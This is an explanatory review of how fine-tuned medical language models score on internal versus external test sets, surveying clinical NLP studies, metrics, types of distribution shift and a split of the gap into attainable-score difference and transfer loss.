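# The generalisation gap between internal and external test sets for fine-tuned language models in medicine

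## What are in-distribution and external tests of a medical language model?

Medical researchers use language models to answer medical questions or to turn free text, such as discharge summaries, pathology reports and prescription notes, into facts that a computer can count. They usually start with a model that has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on examples of one task. They hold back some examples to test the model. These come from the same dataset as the training examples, so they form an internal, or in-distribution, test set. An external test set comes from a source that supplied no fine-tuning data, such as another hospital. Models often score lower on external sets, and the difference between internal and external scores is called the generalisation gap.

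Much of the evidence concerns encoders, which are BERT-family models that label a text or parts of it. Researchers also fine-tune generative models, such as GPT and Llama, which produce text.

### One model, two test sets

Yuan, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers and large language models are efficient feature extractors*, followed the whole sequence using hospital records from Oxfordshire, England. Doctors there who prescribe an antibiotic type the reason, such as "UTI", "chest infection" or "sepsis?source", into a short free-text field. The team wanted a model to sort these entries by type of infection.

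Their best encoder, Bio+Clinical BERT, was already pretrained. Pretraining needs no human labels. A program hides some words in a large corpus, the model predicts them from the words on either side, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct words more probable. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure in *Application of the Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers Model*, for which they built an encoder that assigns injury codes to trauma patients. They picked 15% of the elements in each input, replaced 80% of those with a mask marker and 10% with random other elements, and left the remaining 10% unchanged. The original BERT was pretrained on books and Wikipedia, and Bio+Clinical BERT on biomedical and clinical text.

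To fine-tune a pretrained model, researchers add a small output layer with one output per label, then train on texts that people have labelled. Yuan and colleagues set aside a tenth of 826,533 prescriptions from three Oxford hospitals and took the 4,000 most frequent distinct entries from the rest. Two clinical researchers assigned each entry to one or more of 11 categories, such as urinary, respiratory or prophylaxis, and an infection specialist settled disagreements.

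For the internal test set, the team drew 2,000 prescriptions at random from the tenth they had set aside and labelled them. The external set was another 2,000 prescriptions from the Horton Hospital in Banbury, about 30 miles away. Bio+Clinical BERT reached an average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, of 0.97 on the Oxford set and 0.98 on the Banbury set. Many groups hold back a fifth of their data rather than a tenth. *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events*, for example, divides 1,085 primary-care notes into 868 for training and 217 for testing.

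Performance did not fall in this case, but the external test was fairly easy. Banbury's patients were older (a median of 67 years against 56), but the entries came from the same county, nearly the same years and the same kind of form, and the same project labelled them under the same rules. For the injury-coding model, Tang and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.90 at their own hospital in Chongqing and 0.71 on 244 records from an emergency centre in the same city. The 0.90 is not a purely internal score, because the training records end in December 2022 and the hospital's own test records begin in January 2023.

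### The main tasks

Classifying notes means giving a whole text one or more labels from a fixed list, as in Oxford. An early case comes from i2b2, a series of research competitions on hospital notes. *Heart disease risk factors detection from electronic health records* describes the 2006 round, in which entrants had to identify each patient's smoking status and could answer "unknown".

In named entity recognition, the model marks where each phrase that names an entity begins and ends, and labels its type. The types in the 2010 i2b2 round were medical problems, treatments and tests, so in "chest X-ray showed pneumonia" a correct system marks "chest X-ray" as a test and "pneumonia" as a problem. Relation extraction then determines how two of these phrases are related. *Design of an extensive information representation scheme for clinical narratives* lists the 2010 relations, which include a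 treatment improving, worsening or causing a problem, and a test revealing one.

Question answering covers two different tasks. One is answering exam questions, as in MedQA, which *A roadmap for medical large language models* includes among its representative datasets. These questions don't involve patient records, and the score is accuracy, the share of right answers. The other task is extracting facts from a document. *Leveraging natural language processing for efficient information extraction* turns the field "Tumor Site" into a question, and the model has to find the answer in a pathology report.

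### Precision, recall and F1

Scoring compares the model's output with the human annotation. A true positive (TP) is an item that both the annotators and the model marked, a false positive (FP) is an item that only the model marked, and a false negative (FN) is an item that only the annotators marked. Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of the model's items that are right. Recall is TP / (TP + FN), the share of the annotators' items that the model found. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low if either is low.

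Suppose annotators marked 10 medical problems in a set of notes and a model marked 8. Six of the 8 match the annotation exactly, one is "pneumonia" where the annotators marked "right lower lobe pneumonia", and one is wrong. Exact matching requires the same type and boundaries. Under relaxed (or inexact) matching, an overlap is enough, so "pneumonia" also counts as correct.

| Matching | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
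|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Relaxed | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

The model's output is the same in both rows, so the 11-point difference in F1 comes entirely from the matching rule. Some papers, such as *Clinical concept recognition*, therefore report both scores. The rule can be even stricter in relation extraction. *A crowdsourcing workflow for extracting chemical-induced disease relations from free text* counts a relation as correct only if the document, the chemical and the disease all match.

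When there are several labels, their scores can be averaged in different ways. Say the same notes also contain 90 treatments, on which the model reaches an F1 of 0.90. Macro-F1 is the plain mean of the scores per label, (0.67 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.78, so the 10 problems count as much as the 90 treatments. A mean weighted by the number of mentions gives 0.88, as does micro-F1, which pools all the counts before computing a single score. A weighted average can hide poor performance on individual labels. In Oxford, the original BERT had a weighted F1 of 0.93 but an F1 of 0.23 on its worst category. Macro-F1 gives every label equal weight, but rare labels make it unstable. The 244 external records of Tang and colleagues, for example, cover 83 injury codes, or about three records per code.

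### The gap, and a similar term in statistics

The generalisation gap is a model's internal score minus its external score on the same metric, given here in points (hundredths). Bio+Clinical BERT's gap between Oxford and Banbury is −1 point. The injury-coding model's gap is 16 points of macro-F1 (0.84 at its own hospital and 0.68 at the emergency centre), subject to the caveat about the later period.

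Statisticians use "generalisation error" for something else. It is the expected loss of a model *f* on new examples from the distribution *P* that produced the training data:

R(f) = E[L(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P

where *L* is the penalty for predicting f(x) when the right label is y. Nobody knows *P*, so researchers estimate the error from held-out examples, which is exactly what an internal test set provides. A second hospital's notes come from some other distribution, and R(f) carries no promise about them. A model can have a very low generalisation error and a large generalisation gap. (Some textbooks add to the confusion by using "generalisation gap" for the difference between the error on the training examples and R(f). That quantity measures overfitting, again within one distribution.)

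### Covariate, label and concept shift

Two datasets can differ in their texts, in their labels, or in the relationship between texts and labels. If p(x) is the distribution of texts and p(y|x) is the probability of a label given a text, their product is the joint distribution, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x). *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) classifies distribution shifts by which factor changes.

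Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), does not. For example, doctors at one hospital may write "community-acquired pneumonia" while those at another write "CAP". Annotators would label both as respiratory infection, but a model may fail to do so if the abbreviation was rare in its training data.

Label shift is a change in p(y), the share of each label, while the notes for any given label look the same. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that among patients with an ovarian tumour, 26% of those at oncology centres had a malignant one, against 10% at other centres. A classifier that finds 90% of malignant cases and wrongly flags 10% of benign ones at both kinds of centre would produce 234 true positives and 74 false positives per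 1,000 patients at the oncology centre, and 90 of each at the other. Precision would drop from 0.76 to 0.50 and F1 from 0.82 to 0.64, only because fewer of the tumours are malignant.

Concept shift means that p(y|x) changes, so the same text would get a different label. Under the Oxford rules, the entry "urinary/chest" counts as both urinary and respiratory. A project that allowed only one source per prescription would have to label it differently, and a model that had learned the Oxford rule perfectly would be marked wrong. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, which confusingly calls this case "label shift", points out that it is then unclear what good generalisation would be.

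Real pairs of datasets seldom differ in only one of these ways, and a single external score does not separate them.

### What can make a test external

Any of the following can differ between the fine-tuning data and the test data:

- the hospital, with its own patients, templates and abbreviations
- the specialty, as when a model fine-tuned on cardiology notes meets oncology notes
- the type of document, for example radiology reports instead of discharge summaries
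- the period, since treatments, record systems and patients change
- the language
- the annotation project, meaning another team with other guidelines, possibly working on very similar notes

A change of hospital often brings several of the other changes with it. Research on clinical risk prediction, which mostly uses tables of measurements rather than text, has a similar list. Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, distinguish temporal, geographic, methodological and domain transferability, and they equate external validation with what machine learning researchers call out-of-distribution testing. They also checked 90 publications from 2021 that appeared to contain an external validation. About a quarter described only vaguely what kind of transfer they were testing, which makes a drop in performance, or the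 lack of one, hard to interpret.

### Internal and external validity

Clinical researchers have long used a related pair of terms. A drug trial has internal validity if its conclusion holds for the patients who took part, meaning that the drug, and not something like an age difference between the groups, caused the recovery. It has external validity if the conclusion also holds for patients outside the trial. Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023) apply both terms to language models in *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization*, partly because they think "out-of-distribution" explains too little about why a score falls. A model has internal validity if it scores well because it has learned what the task is about.

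A high score on an internal test set does not establish internal validity. Van Calster and colleagues describe an image model for hip fractures that had a c-statistic of 0.78 on a random held-out split. The c-statistic is the probability that the model ranks a random fracture above a random non-fracture, and 0.5 is chance. The model's c-statistic fell to 0.52 when researchers compared only cases with similar patient characteristics and hospital details, such as the scanner, so nearly all of its apparent skill had come from things other than the fracture.

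The same authors doubt that external validation can ever be complete. Patients and measurements differ between centres and change over time, so a single external test shows only how a model performs in one place and period. They cite a study of 104 cardiovascular risk models whose median c-statistic fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in external data. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised the external figure to 0.68, so about a third of the fall arose because the external patients were more alike and therefore harder to tell apart.

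### MIMIC and i2b2/n2c2

MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) is a database of de-identified records from a single Boston hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The i2b2 competitions (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside) and their successor n2c2 (National NLP Clinical Challenges) provide smaller sets of annotated, de-identified notes.

They are popular because privacy rules keep most hospital notes inside the hospital and annotation takes a lot of expert time. Spasic and Nenadic (2020), in *Clinical Text Data in Machine Learning*, reviewed 110 studies and found that most used notes from the researchers' own institutions, which outsiders could rarely obtain. MIMIC is open to any researcher who completes a training course and signs a data use agreement, as Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) explain in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic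 health record dataset*. It is also large. The notes in this latest edition date from 2008 to 2019 and include 330,485 discharge summaries, according to *The word and the way*. Almost all the clinical-text models in the review *The shaky foundations of large language models and foundation models* were pretrained on the previous edition, MIMIC-III, which has roughly 2 million notes.

An external test set can come from the same hospital as the notes used to train the model. The 2010 i2b2 notes came from three institutions, including Beth Israel Deaconess, the source of MIMIC. *Combining Contextualized Embeddings and Prior Knowledge for Clinical Named Entity Recognition* had only the 426 notes from Beth Israel Deaconess and Partners HealthCare, because the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center's notes had been withdrawn. An encoder pretrained on MIMIC has therefore already been trained on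 the house style of one of the two remaining sources. According to *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification*, one track of the 2022 n2c2 challenge derives from MIMIC-III. If a team fine-tunes on other MIMIC notes and tests on that track, the test notes come from a different annotation project but the same hospital.

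## How far do scores fall when a model meets another hospital's notes?

Published falls in score range from zero to more than 60 points. The largest recent ones come from a network of cancer hospitals in Pakistan and an emergency centre in Chongqing. Somewhat more studies found falls of four points or fewer, but several of those used an easier test.

### Large falls

Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, fine-tuned four encoders on American hospital notes and tested them on notes from the Shaukat Khanum cancer hospitals in Pakistan. The encoders, GatorTron, BioMegatron, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT, date from 2019 to 2022. For concept extraction, also called named entity recognition, the team used the 2010 i2b2 notes, which have three entity types, and a 2018 n2c2 set with nine drug-related types, such as dosage, route and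 adverse event. For answering questions about a patient's notes, they fine-tuned the models on emrQA, a public question set built from American records. Six clinicians labelled 200 Pakistani notes, and the team kept 60 of them for testing concept extraction.

Every encoder's F1 fell by at least 15 points. On the three-type task, BioMegatron fell from 0.87 on American notes to 0.71 on Pakistani ones, and GatorTron from 0.84 to 0.58. Scores fell further on question answering, which the team scored with BLEU and ROUGE-L. Both measure how much the wording of the model's answer overlaps with a reference answer. ROUGE-L fell by between 35 points (BioMegatron, 0.95 to 0.60) and 64 points (ClinicalBERT, 0.93 to 0.29). The abstract gives the minimum falls as 15% and 35%, but these are points. As a share of the internal score, they would be 17% and 37%.

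The same encoders did much better after fine-tuning on Pakistani notes. With only 120 training notes, they reached an F1 of 0.78 to 0.83 when extracting three types of concept and 0.86 to 0.91 when extracting nine. On question answering, local fine-tuning raised ROUGE-L to between 0.79 and 0.90. The American training sets for concept extraction were slightly larger (152 and 163 notes), so the improvement came from where the notes originated or who labelled them rather than from the number of notes.

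Hasheminasab and colleagues attribute the fall to training data that under-represent countries like Pakistan. But in concept extraction, every encoder lost more when it was fine-tuned on the Pakistani notes and tested on the i2b2 notes, where scores were only 0.42 to 0.62. One would expect such a drop between any two very different datasets, whichever countries they came from, and these two also differ in specialty, note type and annotators. The results also probably contain a copying error, because GatorTron and ClinicalBERT have identical external scores on the nine-type task, to the fourth decimal, and identical confidence intervals.

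ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), which the team used without fine-tuning, instead scored higher on the Pakistani notes (F1 of 0.91) than on the i2b2 notes (0.77). The team speculates that a broader training corpus made it less sensitive to local style. The rise isn't a negative generalisation gap, because ChatGPT wasn't fine-tuned on either dataset. The 0.91 also can't safely be compared with the encoders' 0.83, because the team probably scored the two kinds of model differently. ChatGPT's recall equals its accuracy to the last digit in all four concept-extraction tests, which happens when recall is averaged over all labels and weighted by frequency. The encoders' figures don't match in this way.

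The falls in question-answering scores may also overstate how much went wrong. *Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild* (2026) tested a model that writes reports on EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. On one site's recordings, a version trained at another site scored 0.36 on ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, against 0.56 for a version trained at the same site. On BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the generated and reference texts, they scored 0.80 and 0.87. The paper concludes that the outside version kept much of the content but missed the house style. BERTScore seldom drops far even for unrelated texts, so the smaller gap is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks. Still, any metric that counts shared words will penalise a different house style, including in Pakistan.

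The share of wrong codes from Tang and colleagues' injury-coding model in Chongqing rose from 10% to 29% on the external records, though they write that performance "slightly decreases" and that the model has "strong generalization ability". With 244 external records, the margin of error is about six points either way, so chance doesn't explain the increase. Differences between the patients may have contributed, since traffic crashes caused 44% of the injuries at the emergency centre and 14% of those in the training data. Differences in coding may also have played a part, because the codes come from the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which leaves room for judgement, and Tang and colleagues mention in their introduction that institutions may code differently.

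*Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* reports a moderate fall for a classifier that sorts patients' online messages into eight kinds of request. The classifier's weighted F1 was 0.68 on messages from the service that supplied its training data and 0.58 on 497 messages from a national platform. Qwen2.5-7B and HuatuoGPT-II, two generative models that were not fine-tuned on the task, scored about 20 points lower on the second set than on the first. Since neither had been fine-tuned on the first service's messages, the national platform's messages were probably harder to classify or less consistently labelled.

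### Small falls and none

Deng, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models*, fine-tuned the generative model Mistral-24B on German records from a sleep centre in Bern. The model had to identify which of six conditions a patient had: stroke, diabetes, abnormal blood fats, hypertension, atrial fibrillation or disordered breathing during sleep. Its macro-F1 fell only slightly, from 0.92 on 250 Bern records to 0.88 on 250 English discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, even though the hospital, specialty, document type and language had all changed.

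The labelling method also changed, from doctors reading the records in Bern to billing codes in MIMIC. A billing code can record a condition that the summary never mentions, and a model that correctly answers "no" is then scored as having missed a case. Deng and colleagues found that most of the fall was in recall, which such misses would lower. Some of the four-point fall may therefore not reflect model errors, and with 250 records in each test set, chance could account for some of the rest.

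For the largest external test, Homburg, Meijer and colleagues (2023), in *A Natural Language Processing Model for COVID-19 Detection*, fine-tuned a Dutch encoder to recognise COVID-19 consultations in general practitioners' notes from the north, east and south of the Netherlands. F1 was 0.91 on 60,072 held-out consultations from those regions and 0.87 on 234,231 consultations from the west. Precision was at least 0.98 on both, but recall fell from 0.85 to 0.78, so the model missed more cases. Only the results table shows this fall, and the article's running text repeats the internal figures as the external ones.

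Two older studies found little or no fall. Torres-Lopez, Rovenolt and colleagues (2022), in *Development and Validation of a Model to Identify Critical Brain Injuries*, trained a BERT-based model on head CT reports from Yale. Its F1 was 0.984 at Yale, 0.990 on 500 reports from Massachusetts General Hospital and 0.982 on 553 from the University of Wisconsin. The annotators worked from a dictionary of 469 terms in 64 categories, which makes the task close to looking words up. A second program used hand-written rules to decide whether each injury was present, possible or absent. Its F1 fell slightly more, from 0.96 at Yale to 0.93 outside it.

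In *Automating surgical procedure extraction for society of surgeons adult cardiac surgery registry*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Bio+Clinical BERT, the encoder that did best in Oxford, on operation notes from the Cleveland Clinic's main campus. The model fills in entries for a national registry of heart surgery. Its F1 was 0.886 on the main campus and 0.887 and 0.924 at two satellite hospitals, where bypass operations make up a larger share of cases (about 46% against 35%). These figures cover only procedures that occur in more than 5% of operations. On rarer procedures, the model's F1 was 0.30 at the main campus, and they didn't test it at the satellites because there were too few cases.

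A model's score can fall at one external hospital but barely change at another. *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026) reports a classifier's area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision across all levels of recall. The classifier scored 0.887 at the hospital that supplied its training notes, 0.884 at a second hospital and 0.816 at a third. But a classifier trained on the third hospital's own notes reached only 0.824 there, so moving the model accounts for just 0.008 of the 0.071 fall.

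Sometimes the external score is higher. In *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B gave exactly the right diagnosis code for 86% of tumour descriptions from another German institution, a higher share than on the main test set. The paper cautions against drawing strong conclusions from this result because the external set was small and covered a narrow range of tumours.

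The table lists the gaps, roughly from largest to smallest. A range covers the four encoders, and two figures stand for two external hospitals.

| Study | Task and metric | Model | External test set | Internal | External | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasheminasab and colleagues | Question answering, ROUGE-L | Four encoders | Pakistani cancer hospitals | 0.934–0.953 | 0.291–0.604 | 35 to 64 |
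| Hasheminasab and colleagues | Three entity types, F1 | Four encoders | 60 notes, same hospitals | 0.838–0.870 | 0.580–0.711 | 15 to 26 |
| Hasheminasab and colleagues | Nine entity types, F1 | Four encoders | 60 notes, same hospitals | 0.939–0.959 | 0.766–0.782 | 16 to 19 |
| Tang and colleagues | Injury codes, accuracy | BERT-type encoder | 244 records, same city | 0.897 | 0.713 | 18 |
| *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* | Patients' requests, weighted F1 | Trained classifier | 497 messages, national platform | 0.680 | 0.582 | 10 |
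| *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* | Self-harm, AUPRC | Multi-stage classifier | Two other hospitals | 0.887 | 0.884, 0.816 | 0, 7 |
| Deng and colleagues | Six conditions, macro-F1 | Mistral-24B | 250 summaries, Boston | 0.92 | 0.88 | 4 |
| Homburg and colleagues | COVID-19 consultations, F1 | Dutch BERT | 234,231 consultations, another region | 0.907 | 0.870 | 4 |
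| Torres-Lopez and colleagues | Terms in CT reports, F1 | BERT-based model | 500 and 553 reports | 0.984 | 0.990, 0.982 | −1, 0 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Reason for antibiotic, weighted F1 | Bio+Clinical BERT | 2,000 entries, same county | 0.97 | 0.98 | −1 |
| Lee and colleagues | Common heart procedures, F1 | Bio+Clinical BERT | Two satellite hospitals, about 15,000 operations each | 0.886 | 0.887, 0.924 | 0, −4 |

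### What separates the large falls from the small ones?

The studies in the table differ in nearly every respect, so comparing them can only suggest why scores fall. Comparisons within a single study are better evidence because they hold more factors fixed. These comparisons point mainly to differences in how the two sites define the labels.

In the Dutch study, Homburg and colleagues also tested the model in the northern network of practices, which had supplied nearly two-thirds of the development data. In training, a consultation had counted as COVID-19 if the doctor entered the code for a confirmed case, but this test required a positive PCR result within a week of the consultation. F1 on these 8,987 consultations was 0.35, a drop of about 55 points, compared with four points when the model was tested in another region.

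The negative examples changed along with the definition. Those in training dated from 2019, before the pandemic. The new ones were people who tested negative for the virus during the pandemic, and the model flagged 62% of them. So the new task was also much harder, and the study doesn't let us tell how much of the 55 points came from each change.

The Cleveland registry is a milder case. Its definitions change every few years, and Lee and colleagues held out each version in turn while training on the others. F1 was between 0.87 and 0.89 on the four later versions and 0.83 on the oldest. AUPRC was at least 0.97 on the later versions but 0.63 on the oldest. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in the registry, which later separated operations on the aortic root from those on the valve, and to the arrival of valve replacement by catheter. Both changes happened on the main campus.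 This model's performance fell more with older definitions and surgical practice than it did at another hospital.

Shared definitions would also explain why the CT model performed so well at other hospitals, since the same dictionary applied at all three. Differing definitions are consistent with the large falls, because the i2b2 annotators and the six clinicians in Pakistan were separate teams, and injury codes depend on the coder. The Bern result fits less well, because the score barely moved even though the source of the labels changed. Perhaps the six conditions were broad enough to leave little room for disagreement, since two doctors may differ on whether a patient's type 2 diabetes is "poorly controlled" but are unlikely to differ on whether the patient has diabetes.

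The number of labels doesn't consistently predict how far scores fall. It looks important when Chongqing, with 337 codes in its training data, is compared with Bern, which had six. But the CT model handled 64 categories without a fall, and the encoders in Pakistan lost as much with three types as with nine. A long list does lower the score at the hospital that supplied the training data. In *Model selection meets clinical semantics* (2025), a study of diagnosis coding in Taiwan, the best model's F1 at that hospital was 0.75 on all codes and 0.88 on the 50 most common. This doesn't show that long lists make scores fall further at other hospitals.

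How far scores fall depends more on the kind of label than on the number of labels. *SHIELD* (2026) trained encoders to find identifying details in notes so that hospitals can remove them. On an external dataset, one encoder scored 0.94 on dates, 0.96 on ID numbers and 0.99 on phone numbers, but 0.02 on hospital names. Dates and phone numbers look much the same everywhere, but the names of nearby hospitals and clinics differ between institutions. The two datasets also defined the hospital-name category differently, which partly explains the low score. In Pakistan, GatorTron's pattern of errors likewise changed least for labels such as drug names, dosage forms and frequencies.

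Standardised text, such as the fairly formulaic wording of CT reports and operation notes, plausibly helps a model keep its scores at another hospital, but it isn't necessary. *Why Do Self-Harm Prediction Models Struggle to Generalise?* (2026) describes triage notes as short and hastily written, with misspellings and abbreviations that vary between hospitals. That paper set out to explain a gap in an older, non-neural model's scores between two hospitals, yet the newer self-harm system lost almost nothing between what appear to be the same two. The method must therefore matter as well as the text. *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging-large language model Meta AI* also reports only slightly lower scores on external scan reports, with an average F1 of 0.78 for detecting whether a report mentions a condition, although those reports had conclusions a third shorter and a different mix of diseases.

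The effect of sharing a health system is harder to judge. Oxford and Banbury share one, as do the three Cleveland hospitals, and neither model's score fell. But Yale, Massachusetts General and Wisconsin don't share one, and the model's score fell in Chongqing even though the hospitals were in the same city. To isolate this factor, a study would have to test one model both inside and outside its own system. *MedSlice*, a project on splitting notes into sections, did this. It fine-tuned models on breast cancer notes, then tested them on notes from two other cancer specialties at the same institution and on breast cancer notes from the University of California, San Francisco. The outside set had only 50 notes, which is enough to detect a large difference between institutions but not one of a few points. One person labelled them all with the project's own codebook, so the test also leaves out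 any difference in how the two institutions would have labelled the notes.

### How often does anyone check?

Reviews find that clinical language systems are seldom tested on external data. *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care* (Kayira, Elyazori and colleagues, 2026) examined 226 studies published between January 2014 and March 2024. Only 21 of them (9.3%) tested their system on an external corpus, 158 did not, and the rest gave too little information or used existing tools. About 71% drew on a single institution, and none used documents from more than one country. The median test set had 300 documents. Many of the systems used hand-written rules or older statistical methods, so these figures describe testing practice across the field more than for any particular kind of model.

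Reviews that include newer language models had similar findings. *Artificial Intelligence Applications for Automated Data Extraction* covers 14 studies of urological cancer, many with an F1 above 0.90, but 12 of them used only internal tests. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, which covers breast cancer pathology reports, found only one study that validated its model across institutions. *Performance of Natural Language Processing Model in Extracting Information* covers 28 studies of radiology reports. Most were single-centre studies, and a minority reported external validation.

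External validation is more common, though still not usual, for models that predict illness mainly from measurements. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* found it in a third of the studies reviewed. Where these studies compared internal and external results directly, the area under the ROC curve (another name for the c-statistic) often fell by 0.05 to 0.1. For clinical language models, nobody can yet say how often scores fall or by how much on average. Kayira and colleagues judged the tasks and corpora too varied to compare methods, and 21 external tests would have given them little to average anyway.

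Publication bias makes even a rough estimate risky, and it could push the estimate in either direction. The people who built a model run most of its external tests and choose where to run them. The easiest notes to obtain are often those of a sister hospital or a colleague who will use the same codebook. External tests are also optional, so a team with a disappointing result can publish only the internal one. When a paper does report a large fall, it may describe it in mild terms, as in Chongqing.

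Researchers who study the failure to generalise face the opposite pressure. They have reason to pick two datasets that are far apart, and a finding that American models work just as well in Lahore would have drawn less attention than the one Hasheminasab and colleagues published. Small test sets make both problems worse. With 50 or 60 notes, chance alone can move a score by several points either way, and each group of researchers is more likely to publish the result that suits its paper.

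The first pressure is probably stronger overall, because papers that introduce a model far outnumber papers that test someone else's. If so, the small falls in the table somewhat understate what another hospital should expect. The other pressure may have exaggerated the largest falls. The size of both effects is unknown, since published papers don't show how many external tests were run and left out.

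## How much of the fall is due to the model and how much to the test set?

A model's score can fall at another hospital because the model learned patterns that don't apply there, or because that hospital's notes are harder for any model to label. The generalisation gap combines the two effects. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, give the example of a model that scores 90 on its own kind of text and 75 on two other kinds, B and C. A model trained on B would score 80 on B, so only 5 of the 15 lost points are due to the first model. A model trained on C would score 70 on C, which is 5 points lower than the first model, even though the first model's score also fell by 15 points there.

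### Splitting the gap in two

Separating the effects takes a local reference model, which is a model fine-tuned on the external site's own data. Call it *g*, and call the model from elsewhere *f*. Subtracting external(g) from the gap and adding it back changes nothing:

internal(f) − external(f) = [internal(f) − external(g)] + [external(g) − external(f)]

The first bracket is the difference in attainable score. It compares two models, each tested at the hospital whose notes it was fine-tuned on, so it is positive when the external notes are harder. The second bracket is the transfer loss, the points a hospital loses by using the outside model instead of one fine-tuned on its own notes. Calderon and colleagues call the gap the "source drop", the difference in attainable score the "in-domain difference", and the transfer loss the "target drop".

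Among the results in the previous section, the self-harm classifier's fall at the third hospital was due almost entirely to a difference in attainable score. By contrast, at least 20 of the 26 points that GatorTron lost on three entity types in the Pakistani notes were transfer loss, because even the weakest locally fine-tuned encoder scored 20 points higher than GatorTron.

Either part can be negative, so a small gap can hide a large transfer loss. Clinical statisticians met this problem earlier, with much simpler models. In *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016) tested a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury from age, movement and pupil reactions. Its c-statistic was 0.71 in the trial that supplied its data. They tested it on 14 other datasets and refitted it on each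 one to get a benchmark. In one dataset the c-statistic fell to 0.68, but the refitted model also reached only 0.68, so the drop was due to the dataset. In another it rose to 0.72, but the refitted model reached 0.79, so the original had a transfer loss of 0.07 despite the rise.

Refitting three predictors takes seconds, but a local reference model for language needs separate labelled notes from the external site for fine-tuning and testing. Teams usually borrow a model because they have no such notes. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under changed conditions, explains that a fair comparison needs as many training examples from the external site as *f* had from its own, which was not feasible for any of its datasets. The usual compromise is to train *g* on a mixture of both sites' data, keeping the total number of examples constant. This can understate the attainable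 score a little, because the model has to fit both sites at once.

The transfer loss also includes errors that come from not knowing the local labelling rules, rather than from misunderstanding the text, because a local reference model learns those rules along with local wording. The difference in attainable score depends on *g*'s training labels as well as on how hard the notes are, since *g* will do worse if those labels are few or careless.

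Outside medicine, Calderon and colleagues measured over 14,000 shifts between kinds of text, such as product reviews and Wikipedia articles, using 21 models on seven tasks. In five of the tasks, the difference in attainable score explained at least 75% of the variance in the fine-tuned models' gaps. Part of this is arithmetic, because the gap is the sum of that difference and the transfer loss. Still, it means that the difference varied much more from one pair of texts to the next than the transfer loss did.

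The same may not be true of clinical notes. One of the two exceptions was aspect-based sentiment analysis, in which a model finds the features a reviewer mentions and the reviewer's opinion of each. Of the seven tasks, it is the most similar to clinical entity recognition, and the large encoders lost an average of 22 to 24 points on it.

### The 2022 n2c2/UW task

*The 2022 n2c2/UW Shared Task on Extracting Social Determinants of Health* (Lybarger, Yetisgen and Uzuner, 2023) describes a competition, run with the University of Washington (UW), that is one of the few clinical tests to supply all three scores. Entrants had to extract patients' alcohol, drug and tobacco use, employment and living situation from the social history sections of notes, along with details such as whether the drug use was current or past. The sections came from MIMIC-III in Boston and from UW's hospitals in Seattle,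 and the same annotation scheme applied to both.

In the first subtask, teams trained on 1,504 MIMIC sections and tested on 373 others. In the second, they had the same training data but tested on UW sections. For the third, they received UW training data as well and tested on new UW sections. Microsoft's system, a generative model that turns each section into a structured list, came first in all three, with F1 scores of 0.901, 0.774 and 0.889. Using the third score for the local reference model gives

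0.901 − 0.774 = (0.901 − 0.889) + (0.889 − 0.774), or 0.127 = 0.012 + 0.115

On these figures, transfer accounts for nine-tenths of the fall, but the split assumes that *f* and *g* were scored on the same external test set, and they were not. The score of 0.774 comes from 2,010 UW sections and the 0.889 from 518 others. How the organisers chose the two sets matters more than their size. They drew the 518 at random, but 1,751 of the 2,010 had originally been training data. A program had picked 79% of those 1,751 for being varied and hard to classify, using a method designed to over-represent homelessness, drug use and other risk factors.

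The remaining 259 of the 2,010 sections were a random sample, and Lybarger and colleagues report the three best teams' results on them separately. F1 was 0.04 lower than on the MIMIC test for detecting that a section mentions, for example, drug use, and 0.07 lower for extracting the details. The gap on ordinary UW notes was therefore roughly 4 to 7 points rather than 13. Subtracting the small difference in attainable score leaves a transfer loss of perhaps 3 to 6 points, at most about half of the 11.5 that the headline scores suggest. We don't know how a UW-trained model would have done on the hard sections, because they were its training data.

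The reference model learned from 3,514 sections, more than twice as many as *f*, so some of its lead may come from the quantity of data rather than its source. But it was also handicapped, because teams had only two days between receiving the UW training data and submitting their final predictions, compared with almost four months with the MIMIC training data. The other teams' scores show how much a reference model can distort the split.

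| Team | Within MIMIC | MIMIC to UW | With UW training data | Gap | Difference in attainable score | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.901 | 0.774 | 0.889 | 0.127 | 0.012 | 0.115 |
| Children's Hospital of Philadelphia | 0.879 | 0.766 | 0.881 | 0.113 | −0.002 | 0.115 |
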